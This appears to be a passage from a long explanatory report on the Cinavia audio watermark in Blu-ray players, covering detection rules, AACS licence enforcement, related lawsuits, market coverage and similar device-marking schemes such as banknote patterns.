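The player can act earliest when the mark is present from the start and the detector finds it in every interval. Even then, the sound on a pirated copy of a two-hour film plays normally for more than twenty minutes before the player can mute it.

The studio chooses which row of the table applies, because the detector reads that from the payload. A studio must mark long works as long but may mark short works as either, so it could apply the slower rule to a television episode. Studios may choose the secondary rule at any time. AACS LA can also require studios to use it and tell makers that new detectors no longer need the primary rule. The agreement gives AACS LA no equivalent power to require the primary rule.

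### What the count does to errors

Suppose that a copy is in poor condition, and the detector has an 80 per cent chance of finding the mark in any one interval. Suppose also that the intervals are independent, so that a miss in one does not make a miss in the next more likely. The chance of finding the mark in at least 7 of 9 intervals is then

36 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2² + 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.74

where 36 and 9 are the numbers of ways to miss two intervals and one interval. The player would respond in 74 per cent of such cases. The secondary rule for long works requires 13 of 15, and the corresponding chance is only 40 per cent. Its intervals are also half as long, so the detector has less sound to work with and might not reach 80 per cent in each. If the copy is good enough for a 95 per cent chance per interval, the two rules differ much less, at 99 and 96 per cent.

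These figures are for a single run of 9 or 15 intervals, but a film contains several runs. A two-hour film has 36 intervals of 200 seconds, or four separate runs of nine, and the chance that at least one of these runs reaches 7 of 9 is over 99 per cent. Under the secondary rule, the film has 72 shorter intervals, enough for four separate runs of fifteen, and the chance that at least one of them meets the rule is about 87 per cent. Counting overlapping runs would raise both figures. A poor copy is therefore likely to trigger the player eventually, though perhaps not until late in the film.

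Counting greatly reduces false positives in unmarked films. Suppose a poor detector wrongly reports a mark in 1 per cent of unmarked intervals. The chance that it does so in at least 7 of 9 independent intervals is about 3.5 in 10 trillion. A two-hour film contains 28 overlapping runs of nine, so the chance for the whole film is at most about 1 in 100 billion. If people watched a billion unmarked films a year, their players would wrongly mute about one film a century.

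Independence is too generous an assumption, however, because a compression program that damages the mark in one interval probably damages it in the next. In the extreme case, the mark is readable in every interval of 80 per cent of copies and in none of the rest. The detector's average chance per interval is still 80 per cent, but the player responds to exactly 80 per cent of copies under either rule, however many runs the film contains.

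Correlation matters even more for false positives. Suppose one unmarked film in a thousand has a soundtrack that resembles the mark throughout, perhaps because of a constant echo, and the detector wrongly reports a mark in half of its intervals. For such a film, a run of nine has a 9 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. Across all films, the chance is then about 1 in 11,000 per run, hundreds of millions of times higher than under independence. Counting protects well against scattered errors but does very little when a soundtrack resembles the mark throughout. To prevent those false positives, Verance has to rely on the design of the signal, including the combined alterations that Petrovic recommended to keep natural sounds from matching the mark.

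### Film clips in home movies

The long count also allows for personal recordings that include part of a commercial film or pick up a television in the background. Cinavia's *Guidelines for use of protected content in home movies* advise limiting each such use to ten minutes, with at least ten minutes of other video before the next.

This advice fits the thresholds closely. Suppose a home movie includes two ten-minute clips, ten minutes apart, from a feature film marked under the primary rule. Each clip fills three intervals of 200 seconds, so the detector finds the mark in 6 of 9 intervals, one fewer than it needs. A single ten-minute clip from a television episode fills 6 of 9 intervals under the primary rule for short works and 12 of 18 under the secondary rule, each also one short of the threshold. Only the secondary rule for long works leaves a wider margin, with at most 9 marked intervals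 when 13 are required.

These counts assume that a clip starts at the beginning of an interval. A clip that starts partway through one also covers part of an extra interval, and a detector that counted the partial interval could reach the threshold. AACS LA's rules do not state how much marked sound an interval must contain, though Verance's specifications may address this. A cautious person would keep the clips somewhat shorter than ten minutes.

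The guidelines also apply across discs. They advise anyone watching several home movies with film clips in them to play ten minutes of unaffected video from another disc in between. This implies that changing the disc does not reset the count. If it did, someone could split a pirated film across several discs and stay below the threshold on each. AACS LA forbids player makers to reset the detector except as Verance's specifications allow.

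### The quicker rule for cinema copies

The allowance for short clips does not cover films carrying the No Home Use Mark. According to Cinavia, users may never include excerpts of any length from cinema, airline or hotel copies in home recordings.

AACS LA leaves the ordinary test for this mark to Verance's specifications. It gives a figure only for when a detector finds the No Home Use Mark but cannot confirm the flag showing that AACS LA's rules apply. This could happen if a recording is so poor that only part of the payload is readable. If the flag remains unconfirmed but the detector has some evidence of it and finds the mark throughout ten continuous minutes of screened material, the player must act as though the flag were there.

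The ten minutes are therefore a fallback for unclear recordings. The ordinary test is presumably faster, since there is less reason to wait when the detector can read both parts of the payload. Acting sooner is also less likely to annoy honest customers, who should never have a copy with this mark.

### Muting, stopping and the four messages

The response depends on which mark the detector found and whether the customer is playing or copying the film.

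| Message code | Mark | Activity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No Home Use Mark | Playing | Playback stops |
| 2 | No Home Use Mark | Copying | Copying stops |
| 3 | Trusted Source Mark | Playing | Sound mutes for at least 15 seconds |
| 4 | Trusted Source Mark | Copying | Copying stops |

After a stop, the customer has to start playback or copying again from the beginning, as if they had just inserted the disc.

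Muting is milder, because the picture continues. The player must silence every sound output, switch on its mute indicator if it has one, and disable the button that would restore the sound. If the detector sends another notice during the mute, the player restarts the 15-second period. AACS LA sets no maximum, so a maker could mute the sound for longer. If a No Home Use notice arrives while the sound is muted, the player stops the film instead.

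The player must also show a message explaining what has happened. The full message for code 3 tells customers not to adjust the volume, because they might turn it up and be startled when the sound returns. It also says that Cinavia protects the content and that the device is not authorised to play it, and refers them to Cinavia's website. A manufacturer can show a shorter message, such as "Cinavia playback restriction (3)", if it prints the full explanation in the manual.

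AACS LA also restricts what the message may tell customers. Without written permission, it may not refer them to anyone except the maker, Cinavia's website or a postal address that Verance provides for the purpose. It also may not state that AACS LA, Verance or the film companies are responsible for the interruption.

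## How compliance was tested and breaches punished

Player makers gain little from a good detector, so a maker might leave it out, install one that rarely finds anything, or build it so that owners can easily disconnect it. AACS LA tries to prevent this through tests before sale, rules on how makers build the player, and penalties if a faulty player goes on sale.

### Tests before sale

Section 3 of the Adopter Agreement provides for a certification scheme, which starts when AACS LA notifies makers that an authorised tester is available. They then have thirty days to begin testing the designs they already sell. After that date, a maker may not sell a new design to the public until the tester has formally acknowledged that it passed. Older designs can stay on sale in the meantime, but the maker must withdraw any that fail.

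The maker submits a sample player and a completed questionnaire, which has only yes-or-no questions about how the player follows the rules. The tests must be objective and reproducible, give only a pass or a fail, and be detailed enough for makers to run without help. AACS LA can supply tools such as test discs. A pass also covers other models that comply in the same way, so a maker need not submit every new casing or model number. A maker whose sample fails can correct it and try again, or take the dispute to an arbitrator in New York, where the maker has to prove that the sample meets the criteria.

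Once a maker has had a player pass a particular test with an outside tester, it may run that test itself on later players and send in the results. The maker loses this option if its results or answers turn out to be wrong. It usually has to go back to the outside tester when AACS LA changes the test.

Certification gives the maker a "Limited Safe Harbor". Neither AACS LA nor a studio can obtain damages or an injunction under the agreement over the aspects of a player that the outside tester checked, even if those aspects are later found to break the rules. Tests that the maker ran itself give no such protection unless the maker has qualified as an authorised tester and accepts audits by AACS LA. If an outside tester passes a player by mistake, the maker keeps its protection for units sold before AACS LA reports the error.

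The agreement leaves open whether the tests include the watermark detector. They may cover any aspect of the Compliance Rules, including the screening duty, but AACS LA lists the actual tests in a separate document that makers can request. In a simple test, the tester could play an unencrypted disc of a film that carries the Trusted Source Mark and wait for the sound to mute, which would take at least 23 minutes for a long film under the primary rule.

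If an outside tester checks a player's watermark detection and the player passes, its maker is safe from damages over what the test covered. If the tests leave detection out, certification does not protect the maker from a watermark claim.

### Tying the detector to the player

A player could pass such a test and still be easy to tamper with. The detector receives sound from the player and notifies it after finding the mark often enough, so an owner could keep the player from ever muting by blocking either the sound or the notice. Section 7.6.3 of the Robustness Rules therefore requires makers to integrate the detector and player so closely that blocking or altering what passes between them should make playback or copying fail. AACS LA does not prescribe a method. A maker could, for instance, have the detector send the player signed messages at regular intervals and make the player stop if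 they cease.

The general rules for content protection also apply to the detector. If it is software, the maker must disguise the code to make it harder to work out how it operates. The software must also check itself for unauthorised changes, and a change should leave the player unable to decrypt shop-bought discs. If the detector is hardware, removing or reprogramming it should carry a serious risk of the same result. AACS LA suggests soldering components in place instead of plugging them into sockets.

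AACS LA requires less protection for the watermark functions than for decryption and keys. It defines each standard by the tools an attacker might use.

| Attacker's tools | Decryption and keys (section 7.7) | Watermark functions (section 7.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Widely available tools, such as screwdrivers and soldering irons | Must not be enough to defeat the protection | Must make defeat difficult, and a typical consumer should risk serious damage to the player |
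| Specialised but affordable tools, such as debuggers and chip readers | Must not be enough | Must make defeat difficult |
| Professional tools, such as logic analysers and chip disassembly systems | Must succeed only with difficulty | No requirement |
| Products made specifically to bypass the protection | Outside the standard | Outside the standard |

The agreement doesn't explain the difference, but the possible harm also differs. A device key taken from one player can decrypt films for anyone until AACS LA revokes it, and those films stay decrypted. Disabling a detector lets someone play existing copies on one machine. The harm is greater if other owners can easily do the same, which may be why the watermark standard refers to a typical consumer.

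Purpose-made bypass products fall outside both standards, so a maker does not break the rules merely because someone sells a device that defeats its detector. But the maker may have to act if the device shows that an ordinary debugger could have defeated the detector.

Section 7.13 covers players that met the standard when they shipped but would fail it because of later developments. Once the maker has notice or knowledge of such a development, it has eighteen months to stop distributing the old design and switch to one that complies. AACS LA does not require the maker to repair players already in homes. A weakness discovered in 2013 could therefore remain in new players until well into 2014, and in players already sold for as long as people used them.

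### Inspecting a suspect player

AACS LA, the larger film companies and the larger player makers may buy any licensed product on the open market and examine it. A missing watermark detector should be easy to find this way, since the buyer only needs to play a marked copy for long enough. Checking whether the detector resists tampering is harder.

AACS LA or an eligible film company can require an inspection if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a design breaks the agreement. An independent expert, whom both sides must accept, receives a sample, the service manual and technical details such as block diagrams and the program in the form that the machine runs. The maker can withhold the source code, and the agreement does not give the expert permission to convert the program back into readable code. The party that asked for the inspection pays for it, and each design can be inspected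 only once.

### Thirty days to stop

Before going to court, AACS LA or a studio must give the maker written notice, usually followed by thirty days to cure the breach. A maker whose player breaks the Compliance Rules keeps its licence if it stops shipping that model as soon as commercially reasonable, and within the thirty days at the latest. It must not rush out extra stock in the meantime. A maker that repeatedly releases non-compliant products after earlier notices can lose its licence without another chance to cure the breach.

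It is less clear whether a maker that stops shipping also escapes damages. AACS LA treats stopping as a cure "for purposes of this Section 7.1.4 only", which deals with termination. But the damages clause offers the same opportunity to cure as section 7.1.4, so a maker could argue that it owes nothing if it stops in time. A studio could reply that the word "only" preserves its claim over the players already sold. If the maker is right, a company could sell players without detectors until someone noticed, then withdraw the model and pay no damages.

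If the maker does not cure the breach, AACS LA or an eligible studio can seek an injunction. The maker accepts in the agreement that money may not be adequate compensation, which whoever seeks the injunction would otherwise have to argue. For watermark breaches, though, the injunction can only prohibit further sales of the offending units, or stop the maker from activating more of them online without a corrective update. It cannot force the maker to recall players or add a detector to those already sold.

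### One million dollars per design

The agreement also sets liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance because the actual loss would be hard to calculate. For a material breach of the watermark duties, the maker owes AACS LA $1 million per "Implementation". For other material breaches of the Compliance Rules that leave AACS technology or films unprotected, it owes $8 million. The lower sum for watermark breaches is consistent with the lower standard of protection.

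An Implementation is a way of building the protection and does not always correspond to a retail model. Two players with different names and casings but the same internal design count as one. A single model can count as several if its maker buys chips from suppliers that implement the protection differently. A company with nine separately designed players, all without detectors, could therefore owe $9 million.

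Damages of $1 million come to $1 a player for a design that sold a million units and $100 a player for one that sold 10,000, which could exceed the price of a cheap machine. The damages are also more than three times the highest Cinavia licence fee that AnandTech reported, so a maker could not expect to save money by leaving out the detector and paying them. It could still expect to save money if it thought discovery unlikely, or if withdrawing the model in time would cancel the debt.

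### Which studios can sue

AACS LA lets some film companies enforce parts of the Adopter Agreement in court as third-party beneficiaries, even if they have not signed it. A company can usually qualify with $5 million a year in sales of AACS-protected titles. The conditions are much stricter for watermark breaches. The company must hold a Verance licence to embed the mark, and its American box office revenue must roughly match that of the smallest member of the Motion Picture Association of America, the major studios' trade group. A smaller company may mark its films but has to rely on AACS LA or a major studio to act against a player that does not respond to the mark.

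Rival player makers also cannot sue a competitor that saves money by leaving out the detector, although they can enforce some duties of film companies and disc producers. They are the companies most likely to notice that a competitor isn't screening, but they can only report it.

A studio that wins liquidated damages may use them to cover its legal costs. It must pass the rest to AACS LA for the benefit of all licensees, perhaps through lower fees or further enforcement. Since a studio could not profit from the damages, it would sue to protect its films. The winner can also recover reasonable lawyers' fees from the loser, but a studio or AACS LA as plaintiff must meet a higher standard, showing a material breach by "clear and convincing evidence". If several studios sue separately over the same breach, the maker pays the fixed sum only once.

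### Why the keys stay valid

AACS LA has a more direct means of enforcement in the Media Key Block, which could stop a non-compliant player from decrypting new discs, but section 10 does not allow AACS LA to use it for a watermark breach. AACS LA may revoke device keys when, for example, someone has published, stolen or cloned them, when someone has used a player to extract secret keys, or when a court or other government authority orders it. The section expressly forbids revocation for any other breach by the maker, so a player without a detector keeps playing new discs.

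This restriction protects customers, who would otherwise lose the use of their players because of a manufacturer's breach. It also makes the keys much less useful for punishing a manufacturer than for persuading it to sign the licence.

AACS LA also cannot refuse a maker's orders for new keys just because the maker's players lack detectors. It may suspend orders if the maker ignores a notice about revoking keys, fails to complete the steps that follow a revocation, or has not paid what it owes. Unpaid damages for a watermark breach might count as such a debt, which would give AACS LA an indirect way to cut off the supply of keys.

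If AACS LA ended a licence for a breach, the maker would have to stop making and selling players and return or destroy its unused keys. It would not get the ninety days to sell finished stock that AACS LA allows when a licence ends for most other reasons. Players already in homes might also be affected if they used shared keys. AACS LA revokes these automatically after about seventeen months, and the maker has to send out replacements. AACS LA can also decline to renew a licence, with six months' notice, after the first five years or at any later anniversary. Either step would be drastic for a large manufacturer, so AACS LA might hesitate to take it over one faulty model.

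### The absence of a public Cinavia case

No lawsuit over a player's failure to detect Cinavia appears to be public. Verance did sue Samsung in a New York court, but over licensing fees, according to TorrentFreak's *Samsung Faces $1.3m Lawsuit Over Cinavia Anti-Piracy Tech Licensing Fees* (2020). Samsung had licensed Cinavia in 2011 and, by Verance's count, made more than 40 million Blu-ray players with it. Until 2017, Samsung belonged to a partner programme in which Verance waived certain fees for companies that met "enhanced technical requirements".

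Verance alleged that Samsung could no longer meet those requirements in 2017, so it removed Samsung from the programme and offered new contracts, which Samsung did not sign. Verance sought about $1.01 million in fees for seven million products that Samsung shipped between July 2017 and September 2019, or roughly 14 cents each, plus about $299,000 in late charges. The alleged failure to meet the technical requirements was the closest the dispute came to compliance, and as TorrentFreak describes it, Samsung lost a discount as a result. Verance alleged that Samsung kept shipping players with Cinavia for more than two years without paying for it, not that Samsung left out the detector. This is what one would expect if AACS LA's requirement applied regardless of Samsung's relations with Verance.

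The lack of a public compliance case is weak evidence that makers obeyed. AACS LA begins with a private notice, and if a maker corrected its player within thirty days, there would normally be no public record. Arbitrations over failed tests are confidential, and nobody may have examined the less popular brands. TorrentFreak mentions a steady stream of complaints from people whose players and consoles would not play pirated copies, which is better evidence that many players did detect the mark. But neither the complaints nor the lack of a public case shows what share of models complied or how often AACS LA sent a notice.

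### How courts enforced the DVD licence

The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) licenses the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts DVDs. This licence gives a better idea of what happens when a maker refuses to back down. According to the court in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n*, the association's board had five directors from film companies, three from consumer electronics makers, three from computer makers and one at large. Eligible studios could enforce the licence as third-party beneficiaries, as they can under the AACS agreement.

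RealNetworks, a software company, had signed the CSS licence and developed RealDVD, a program that saved copies of DVDs to a computer's hard drive. On 30 September 2008 it asked a federal court in California to declare the program lawful. The same day, several major studios sued to stop the program, alleging that RealNetworks had broken the licence and violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law against circumventing copy protection. In August 2009 the court granted a preliminary injunction against RealDVD, before a full trial.

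The DMCA would probably have been less useful to the studios against a player without a Cinavia detector. It does not generally require makers to design products that respond to a particular protection measure, and a player that does not read a watermark breaks no encryption. The case would therefore have depended mainly on the contract.

Kaleidescape, which sold home servers that stored copies of their owners' DVDs, resisted for much longer. The DVD CCA sued it in 2004 for breach of the CSS licence. In 2007 the trial judge ruled for Kaleidescape, finding that the technical specification the DVD CCA relied on was not part of the contract. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2009, and the trial court issued an injunction in 2012. The case ended with a settlement, announced on 2 June 2014, under which Kaleidescape dropped its appeal against the injunction (Kaleidescape, 2014).

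Kaleidescape's early victory would be hard to repeat under the AACS agreement, because section 11.2 makes the Compliance Rules, the other exhibits and the AACS specifications part of the contract. Both DVD cases concerned products that made copies the licensor considered forbidden. A maker that left out the detector would instead have omitted a function its licence required, and a court would have little obvious reason to treat such a clear duty as less binding. But a maker willing to litigate for as long as Kaleidescape did could have sold players without detectors for years before a final ruling.

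Kaleidescape later obtained a place in the Blu-ray system. AACS LA's *Table C2 Copy Methods* includes a method for decrypting an AACS-protected film and re-encrypting it with Kaleidescape's system. A company using this method must be an Adopter in good standing, and its qualified employees must carry out or direct the work in a secure environment. Makers may not build the method into the players they sell.

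## What the Cinavia requirement achieved and what escaped it

Verance counted more than 168 million devices with a Cinavia detector by June 2014, five years after AACS LA published its final agreement. TV Tech's *Sony Extends Use of Cinavia to Protect 4K Content* reported this figure and a rise of 55 million in one year. Verance's web page *Cinavia* now gives a total of over 300 million and states that all makers of Blu-ray devices have adopted the technology. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these counts, but Samsung's 40 million players make them believable.

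Games consoles account for part of the total. The PlayStation 3 had a Cinavia detector, and Sony and Microsoft later included detectors in the PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One respectively.

Among licensed players, those made before 2012 were the main gap in the requirement. AACS LA's interim licence had prohibited detection. Under the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Watermark Clause in Contracts*, products made under that licence "shall not respond" to either mark until the maker signs a final agreement. A maker that wanted to add detection early, as Sony did in 2009, had to sign first.

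Some players made after the deadline may also have lacked detectors. In the AnandTech article *Cinavia DRM*, Ganesh T S (2012) took the requirement to cover only models submitted for certification after 1 February 2012. Industry insiders told him that the Blu-ray Disc Association's tests would not check for Cinavia for another eight to twelve months, and that they expected players without it to pass until then. AACS LA's published rules are stricter because they apply to every unit produced from the sunrise date, including units of older models. Philips followed the stricter reading, but a less careful maker could have passed the association's tests while breaking its AACS licence.

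### Half of the leading films

A detector has no effect on an unmarked film, and studios could choose whether to mark theirs. Universal and Sony Pictures had licensed Verance's watermark since 2003, according to CDRinfo, and a Warner Bros. executive endorsed its use on Warner discs. No Blu-ray title carried the mark in mid-2007. By mid-2014, Verance counted 300 marked cinema and home releases, including half of the 60 highest-earning films in American cinemas in 2013.

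Verance still says on its website that half of Hollywood's output is protected. It also cites more than 50 million films and television programmes, a number so high that it must refer to copies, not titles. The page gives no breakdown by studio or year, and Verance does not appear to publish a list of marked films, so the share of new releases that carry the mark in 2026 is unknown. But if the 2013 proportion is typical, even a detector in every machine would have missed about half of the most popular films.

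### Three copies on a PlayStation 3

Ganesh T S tested the detector by playing three marked copies on a PlayStation 3. Two were Blu-ray films with re-encoded audio and video. The console muted one after more than 20 minutes, which fits AACS LA's counting rules for long films. It muted the other within a minute, much sooner than those rules allow. He does not explain the difference, but the console may have carried over a count from something it had played earlier.

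The third was a five-minute clip from a camcorder recording made in a cinema. The sound was so noisy that he thought it had come through a microphone, yet the console stopped the clip within seconds. These files show that the mark could survive re-encoding and, in at least one case, a poor cinema recording, but three files are too few to show how often the detector worked.

Ganesh T S does not say whether his files reached the console on a disc, a USB drive or a network, but he expected any player with a detector to mute copies stored on a hard drive as well. If he was right, some makers went beyond Part 4, which is mostly limited to discs, perhaps because sending all sound through the detector was simpler than sending only the sound from discs.

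Studios also directly pressured player makers over these files. Oppo, a maker of expensive disc players, issued a software update that stopped its BDP-93 from playing disc images, which are complete copies of a disc in a single file, and cited pressure from studios as the main reason.

### Machines that needed no keys

Many other machines could play a copied film without AACS keys, so their makers had no reason to sign the licence. The table is based on Ganesh T S's account of the market in March 2012.

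| Machine | AACS licence? | What it did with a marked copy |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 with current software | Yes | Muted the sound or stopped the film |
| Older Blu-ray player without a Cinavia update | Yes | Played it |
| Media box with a Blu-ray drive, such as the Popcorn Hour C300 | Yes | Existing models had passed certification before the requirement, and their successors were likely to need a detector |
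| Media box without Blu-ray playback, such as the WD TV Live or Boxee Box | No | Played it |
| Computer running VLC, a free video player | No | Played it |

Someone whose Blu-ray player muted a film could instead buy a media box, a small device that plays video files on a television and had no Cinavia detector. The cheapest cost about $40 at the time, slightly less than the $49 that some shops had charged for a Blu-ray player the previous November.

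VLC's developers could not easily have met the licence terms even if they had wanted to sign. VLC is open-source, so anyone may read and change its code, whereas the Robustness Rules require code that is disguised and resists changes. GNU Project's *UHD Blu-ray Denies Your Freedom* quotes similar terms from the licence for the newer Ultra HD discs and objects that they exclude free software. AACS LA had no contract with such developers in which it could require a detector, and it would be as hard to find one with people who download open-weight AI models and run them on their own computers.

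Ganesh T S concluded that Cinavia was almost useless against piracy. People who downloaded films or copied them from their own discs could watch them on a computer or a cheap media box. In his view the detector worked only against counterfeit Blu-ray discs, and he had never heard anyone in the industry describe those as a problem.

His own test weakens this argument, because the PlayStation 3 was a licensed machine that also played files. Its owners complained so much about Cinavia that websites appeared to help them avoid it. The detector was never likely to stop determined pirates, but it did interrupt pirated films for these owners, at least until they found another way to watch. This fits the purpose Verance describes, which was to persuade casual viewers, who choose piracy because it is easy, that buying or renting the film would be easier.

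### Contracts with streaming services

Studios could try to reach more machines through the services that streamed their films. The sample clause in Law Insider's collection applied only to new devices that could play Blu-ray discs and also receive films from elsewhere. Requiring the ability to receive other films makes sense, because a device that plays only one service's films would never play a pirated copy. But requiring Blu-ray playback meant that the clause mostly covered machines that already needed an AACS licence, and it added little for televisions or media boxes without a disc drive.

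MovieLabs, a research company whose members are film studios, went further in its specification for protecting high-quality films, first published in 2013. A TV Tech article based on an announcement by Verance calls Cinavia a "required component" of the specification. The wording in MovieLabs (2018) is weaker. It uses "shall" for most security measures, but says only that a compliant system "should" apply Cinavia's playback controls to all content. Closed systems, such as those that show films on aircraft, are exempt. Each studio decides which parts of the specification to require.

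According to MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology*, industry partners have widely implemented the specification, and a fourth revision appeared in August 2024. But the specification contains dozens of measures, so its wide use does not show how many services adopted the Cinavia recommendation.

Sony's FMP-X1 and FMP-X10 media players are the clearest example of Cinavia detection outside disc players. Both downloaded films in 4K, which has about four times as many pixels as ordinary high definition. The FMP-X10 also played recordings from its owner's camera, so it was not a closed system. TV Tech also mentions set-top boxes but names no other maker. Sony had an unusual reason to cooperate, since its own film studio stood to gain from the detector.

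### Workarounds and the DVDFab case

From about 2013, software companies openly sold products to defeat or avoid Cinavia. Some of them also sold programs that removed the encryption from discs. AACS LA had already begun suing companies that sold such programs. By March 2012 it had sued SlySoft, the maker of AnyDVD, in Antigua, where SlySoft was based.

AACS LA's longest public case was against DVDFab, a Chinese disc-copying program. AACS LA sued in New York in February 2014 under the DMCA. The court allowed it to notify the defendant, Feng Tao, by email because he lived in China (Letters Blogatory, *Case of the Day*, 2018). Tao did not respond at first, and in March 2014 Judge Vernon Broderick granted a preliminary injunction.

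The order covered the company's websites, domain names and social media accounts. Digital Digest reported that it also covered money held by payment companies such as PayPal, and that other sellers withdrew their own disc-copying products. Techdirt's *Ridiculously Broad Ruling Against DVD Ripper Software Has Court Allow Seizure* (2014) criticised the order as an attempt to remove DVDFab from the internet entirely.

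Tao then asked the court to limit the order to the United States, promising to stop doing business with American customers. AACS LA replied that the software was still on sale there through new websites. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Court Extends Global Shutdown of DVD Ripping Software* (2015) reports that the judge found Tao's explanations "not credible". He added nine domain names to the order and kept its worldwide reach, reasoning that nothing narrower would work.

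In 2016 AACS LA returned to court because it had again bought and downloaded the program from the United States without hiding its location. It asked for a penalty of $10,000 a day until the sales stopped. TorrentFreak's *DVDFab Has Ignored Court’s Shut Down Order, AACS Says* also reports that SlySoft had closed by then, but a successor, RedFox, had taken over AnyDVD without significant changes.

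AACS LA kept winning in court. On 3 May 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the order, including its warning to foreign companies. Midpage's *Advanced Access Content Sys. Licensing Adm'r, LLC v. Tao* (2017) summarises the ruling as meaning that a registry or payment processor that knows of the order can be liable if it helps Tao to break it. The case ended with AACS LA being awarded $14.9 million, as *Blu-Ray Industry Players Score $14.9M DMCA Win* (Karpan, 2023) reported more than nine years after the suit began. It is unclear whether AACS LA has collected any of the money.

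The case concerned the encryption on discs, so it did not settle whether selling a product that defeats only the watermark breaks American law. It still mattered for Cinavia, because someone who wants to copy a Blu-ray film usually has to remove the encryption first. The orders made the software harder to sell, but AACS LA could do nothing about the copies people had already made.

### Who paid for detection

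Someone who bought a counterfeit disc believing it was genuine had already paid for it when the player muted it after about twenty minutes. The on-screen message at least showed that something was wrong with the disc.

People who copied films they owned had a different complaint. A copy on a hard drive still plays if the disc is scratched, and it starts faster. When Ganesh T S timed one film on a computer, the original disc took 2 minutes 19 seconds to reach the opening scene, including menus and copyright warnings, while a file containing only the film took 4 seconds. Removing the encryption to make a copy was generally illegal in the United States, but he argued that personal copies should count as fair use and that AACS LA should exempt media boxes that play them. The detector could not distinguish a copy the owner made at home from one downloaded from a pirate site, because both can carry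 the same Trusted Source Mark.

Makers paid Verance fees, which Ganesh T S describes as annual and based on how many players a company made. He expected them to pass the cost on to customers, who gained nothing from the detector. The fee per machine was probably small. At 14 cents per device, the rate Verance later sought from Samsung, fees for the 168 million devices in use by June 2014 would have totalled about $24 million. That excludes what makers spent on engineering and answering complaints.

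### No independent measure of piracy

Whether the requirement reduced piracy is unknown. No independent study appears to have measured its effect on illegal copying or on film sales.

In 2014 Verance credited Cinavia with an extra $365 million of American spending on cinema tickets, discs, rentals and digital films since the technology's launch. Its website now claims that Cinavia generates "over 10%" in additional sales. Verance gives no method for the 10% figure, and TV Tech's article on the 2014 estimate does not explain how the company reached it.

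The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. The marked releases had earned more than $15 billion in American cinemas by mid-2014, and $365 million is 2.4 per cent of that. The share would be smaller if the $15 billion included disc sales and rentals, as the $365 million does. The later claim could refer to a narrower kind of sale, or the effect could have grown, but Verance's page supports neither explanation.

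Any effect would depend on what people did after the player muted the sound. Some may have bought or rented the film, as Verance hoped, while others moved the file to a computer and kept watching. Complaints show that detectors interrupted people, but not how many people did each.

Studios marked about half of the top 60 films of 2013, so a researcher could have compared disc sales and rentals of the marked and unmarked films. But studios chose which films to mark, and may have chosen those they expected pirates to copy most, so this comparison could make Cinavia look less effective than it was. A better design would compare households whose consoles gained a detector through a software update with households whose machines had none, measuring both groups' spending before and after the update. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

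Even a tenth of the effect Verance estimated in 2014 would have been worth $36.5 million, more than the $24 million in device fees calculated above. But the studios would have received most of that money, while the device makers paid the fees.

### Ultra HD discs and a smaller market

AACS2, the separately licensed system for Ultra HD Blu-ray, dates from September 2015. AACS LA emphasised in a 2018 submission to the US Copyright Office that AACS2's compliance rules were also entirely separate. The older agreement's requirement to detect Cinavia therefore does not automatically apply to Ultra HD discs.

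Verance describes Cinavia as a required part of the protection for Ultra HD content. Sony's manuals offer some support for this. ManualsLib's *Copy Protection* reproduces a Cinavia notice from a Sony Ultra HD player, and the instructions for a later model, the UBP-X800M2, include the notice too. But both machines also play ordinary Blu-ray discs, so Sony needed the older licence and its detector anyway. The notices show that these Ultra HD players contain Cinavia, but not that the AACS2 licence requires it.

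AACS LA's testing is stricter under AACS2. Its *License AACS* states that every AACS2 product must pass certification by an authorised tester, and that its maker must complete a two-step consultation on how well the product resists tampering. If AACS2 does require detection, leaving out the detector would be harder for a maker than it was in 2012.

In 2026 Verance still markets Cinavia to studios and manufacturers, but fewer people need a disc player. Verance's figures for Samsung fell from an average of more than five million players a year between 2011 and 2017 to roughly three million a year for the shipments in the fee dispute. Across all makers, Verance's count rose by 55 million in the year to June 2014. If its current total of just over 300 million is up to date, the average increase since then has been only about 11 million a year. The website does not date that total, so the true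 rate may be higher.

Ganesh T S warned in 2012 that Cinavia would drive customers away, because people who copied their discs would see less reason to buy them. He gave no sales figures, and Blu-ray sales were still rising at the time. Streaming was already attracting viewers because it was quicker and more convenient, which probably better explains why disc sales later declined.

Whatever its cause, the decline weakened AACS LA's leverage. AACS LA can still require companies that build disc players to include detection, but a phone, a streaming stick or a television without a disc drive doesn't need AACS keys. A studio that wants detection in those devices has to negotiate for it in its contracts with streaming services, which can refuse.

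## Other attempts to make devices recognise a mark

AACS LA got detectors into disc players because it controlled keys that the makers needed. Central banks and American lawmakers wanted copiers, recorders and televisions to recognise a signal and act on it, but they had no such keys. The central banks asked manufacturers to cooperate, while Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, tried to compel them.

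| Signal | Devices | What bound the makers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and watermark in banknotes | Colour copiers, scanners, printers, image editors | Agreements with central banks | Still in use |
| Pulses in an analogue video signal | Videotape recorders | Act of Congress, 1998 | Covers only analogue tape |
| Copying code sent with digital sound | Digital audio recorders | Act of Congress, 1992 | Computers fell outside it |
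| Code in a digital television broadcast | Television receivers | FCC rule, 2003 | A court struck it down in 2005 |
| Watermark and copying code in analogue video | Devices that digitise video | Bill in Congress, 2005 | Never passed |

### Five circles on a banknote

Many banknotes carry a small visible pattern that colour copiers detect. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) describes it as five circles, each a millimetre across, usually yellow but often green or orange. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so the circles stand out in the blue part of a colour scan. The copier can find them with a matched filter, which compares every part of the scan with a template of the circle. It can then check whether the circles form the right pattern. This check can be simple because the ratios of the distances between the circles stay the same when the note is rotated or enlarged.

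*Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) discusses one photocopier that refused items with the pattern of circles and copied items without it. Anyone who printed the same circles on a private document could therefore have stopped that machine from copying it.

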